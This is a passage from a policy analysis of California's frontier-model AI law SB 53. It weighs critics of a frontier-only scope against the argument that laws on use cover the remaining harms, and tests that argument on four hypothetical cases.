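California is creating an official record of AI safety incidents, but it will be skewed towards frontier models. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Legislature only "encouraged" these developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models, and said nothing about companies with no frontier model.

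The encouragement may not work as written, because the law defines every type of critical safety incident by reference to a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Under a strict reading, an incident involving a smaller model can't be a critical safety incident. If the first summary contains only incidents with frontier models, that will reflect the reporting rules and won't be evidence that smaller models are safer.

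Lawsuits are a more detailed source, but they are not independent of one another. The eight states use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints. The complaints are better understood as one set of allegations filed in eight courts than as eight separate investigations.

The records show that people report serious harm of kinds that frontier laws don't cover, but they can't show which models cause most of it. They also can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because a rare disaster would be absent from almost any record until it happened, whether or not the precautions were working.

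### The argument over a frontier-only law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known objection to laws aimed only at the largest models when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

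A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, to which both objections apply. Its coverage doesn't depend on where a system is used either, and legislators had just removed smaller models from it. SB 53 requires much less of developers than the earlier bill, so a badly drawn boundary does less damage to the companies it covers, but the lighter requirements don't help people harmed by a model the law doesn't cover.

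CCIA, the technology trade association, also argues that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models. DeepSeek demonstrated this. But CCIA opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and it was not asking for a law that also regulated small developers, so its argument did more to weaken the case for the bill than to suggest how to cover the models it would miss.

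Gina Helfrich objects that talk of the frontier draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Her objection applies wherever a law draws the line. Attention to frontier models evidently doesn't rule out attention to existing harms, since the EU adopted its nudification ban while regulating the most capable models, and eight states sued over ordinary consumer harms a year after California passed a frontier law. But legislators' time is limited, and the objection is hard to test because nobody can observe the laws they would have passed instead of frontier ones.

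Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is too weak even for the models it covers. If a company discovers that a system already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law does not require the company to reduce that risk. The law also does not provide for outside checks on whether companies keep their commitments. Illinois will require such checks from 2028. On this view, extending SB 53 to more models without strengthening it would mostly produce more documents.

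Maldonado gives the clearest reply to those who want a wider law, arguing that frontier laws were never meant to protect privacy or civil rights. Other laws do that by regulating how people use a system rather than how it was built. Maldonado cites Colorado's law on automated decisions, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decision-making. Adding every harm to the frontier category would make it a catch-all and dilute rules designed for a few exceptional models.

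This division of labour has strong advantages. A hiring rule, for instance, protects applicants from a discriminatory tool better than a rule about models does. In its findings, the California legislature gave the related reason that the law should follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

However, this reply holds only if the laws on use are in force. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus has delayed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but for at least another year the AI Act will regulate the most capable models more closely than the hiring tools that companies build on them.

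### Four cases under California law

California is a fair place to test the reply because it has a narrow frontier law and many laws on how AI is used. None of the models in these hypothetical cases is a frontier model.

| Case | SB 53 | Other California law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot built on a 3 × 10^25 model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts | No duties for this model | Consumer protection and product liability claims; companion chatbot rules |
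| An employer rejects applicants with a tool that a start-up built on a downloaded model | None | Employment discrimination law; rules on automated decisions |
| A foreign website makes nude images of Californians with a small image generator | None | Victims can sue over sexual deepfakes |
| A small laboratory publishes a 5 × 10^24 model that is nearly as good at cyberattack as the leading models | None | Training-data documentation; criminal law against anyone who later uses it in an attack |

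Lawsuits and other statutes can address chatbot harms that a frontier-only law misses. A group led by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. That rule can prevent harm instead of only compensating for it, and it applies at any level of compute. The main uncertainty is whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot.

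Discrimination law protects the job applicants too, since an employer can't avoid it by buying a tool from someone else. Rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved, which makes discrimination claims harder to bring in practice. From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will address this by requiring many employers to tell applicants when they use such a tool. The start-up's lack of duties under a frontier law therefore makes little difference to the applicants.

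Victims of the image website have a legal claim but may have nobody to sue. The EU's experience suggests that an outright ban would not solve this by itself. A wider frontier law would not solve it either, because whoever trained the image generator may have published it years earlier and has no control over the website. The problem is a lack of enforcement, so the reply to critics of a frontier-only law also holds in this case.

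It fails in the last one. Laws on use apply only when someone uses a model in a way they cover, and so far nobody has misused the laboratory's model. Once the model is public, criminal law can punish an attacker but can't withdraw the copies. The laboratory has to document its training data, but this doesn't show how capable the model is at cyberattack, and no Californian law requires the laboratory to test for that capability before publication. The potential harm is the kind SB 53 was written to address, but the model falls below the law's compute threshold. A specialised biology model could be in the same position.

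Maldonado's proposal would help cover this model. Maldonado wants frontier law to stay narrow, but also wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition could address a narrow set of harms without being limited to the largest training runs. Someone would still have to find the model, because a laboratory this small has no duty to tell the state what it is training.
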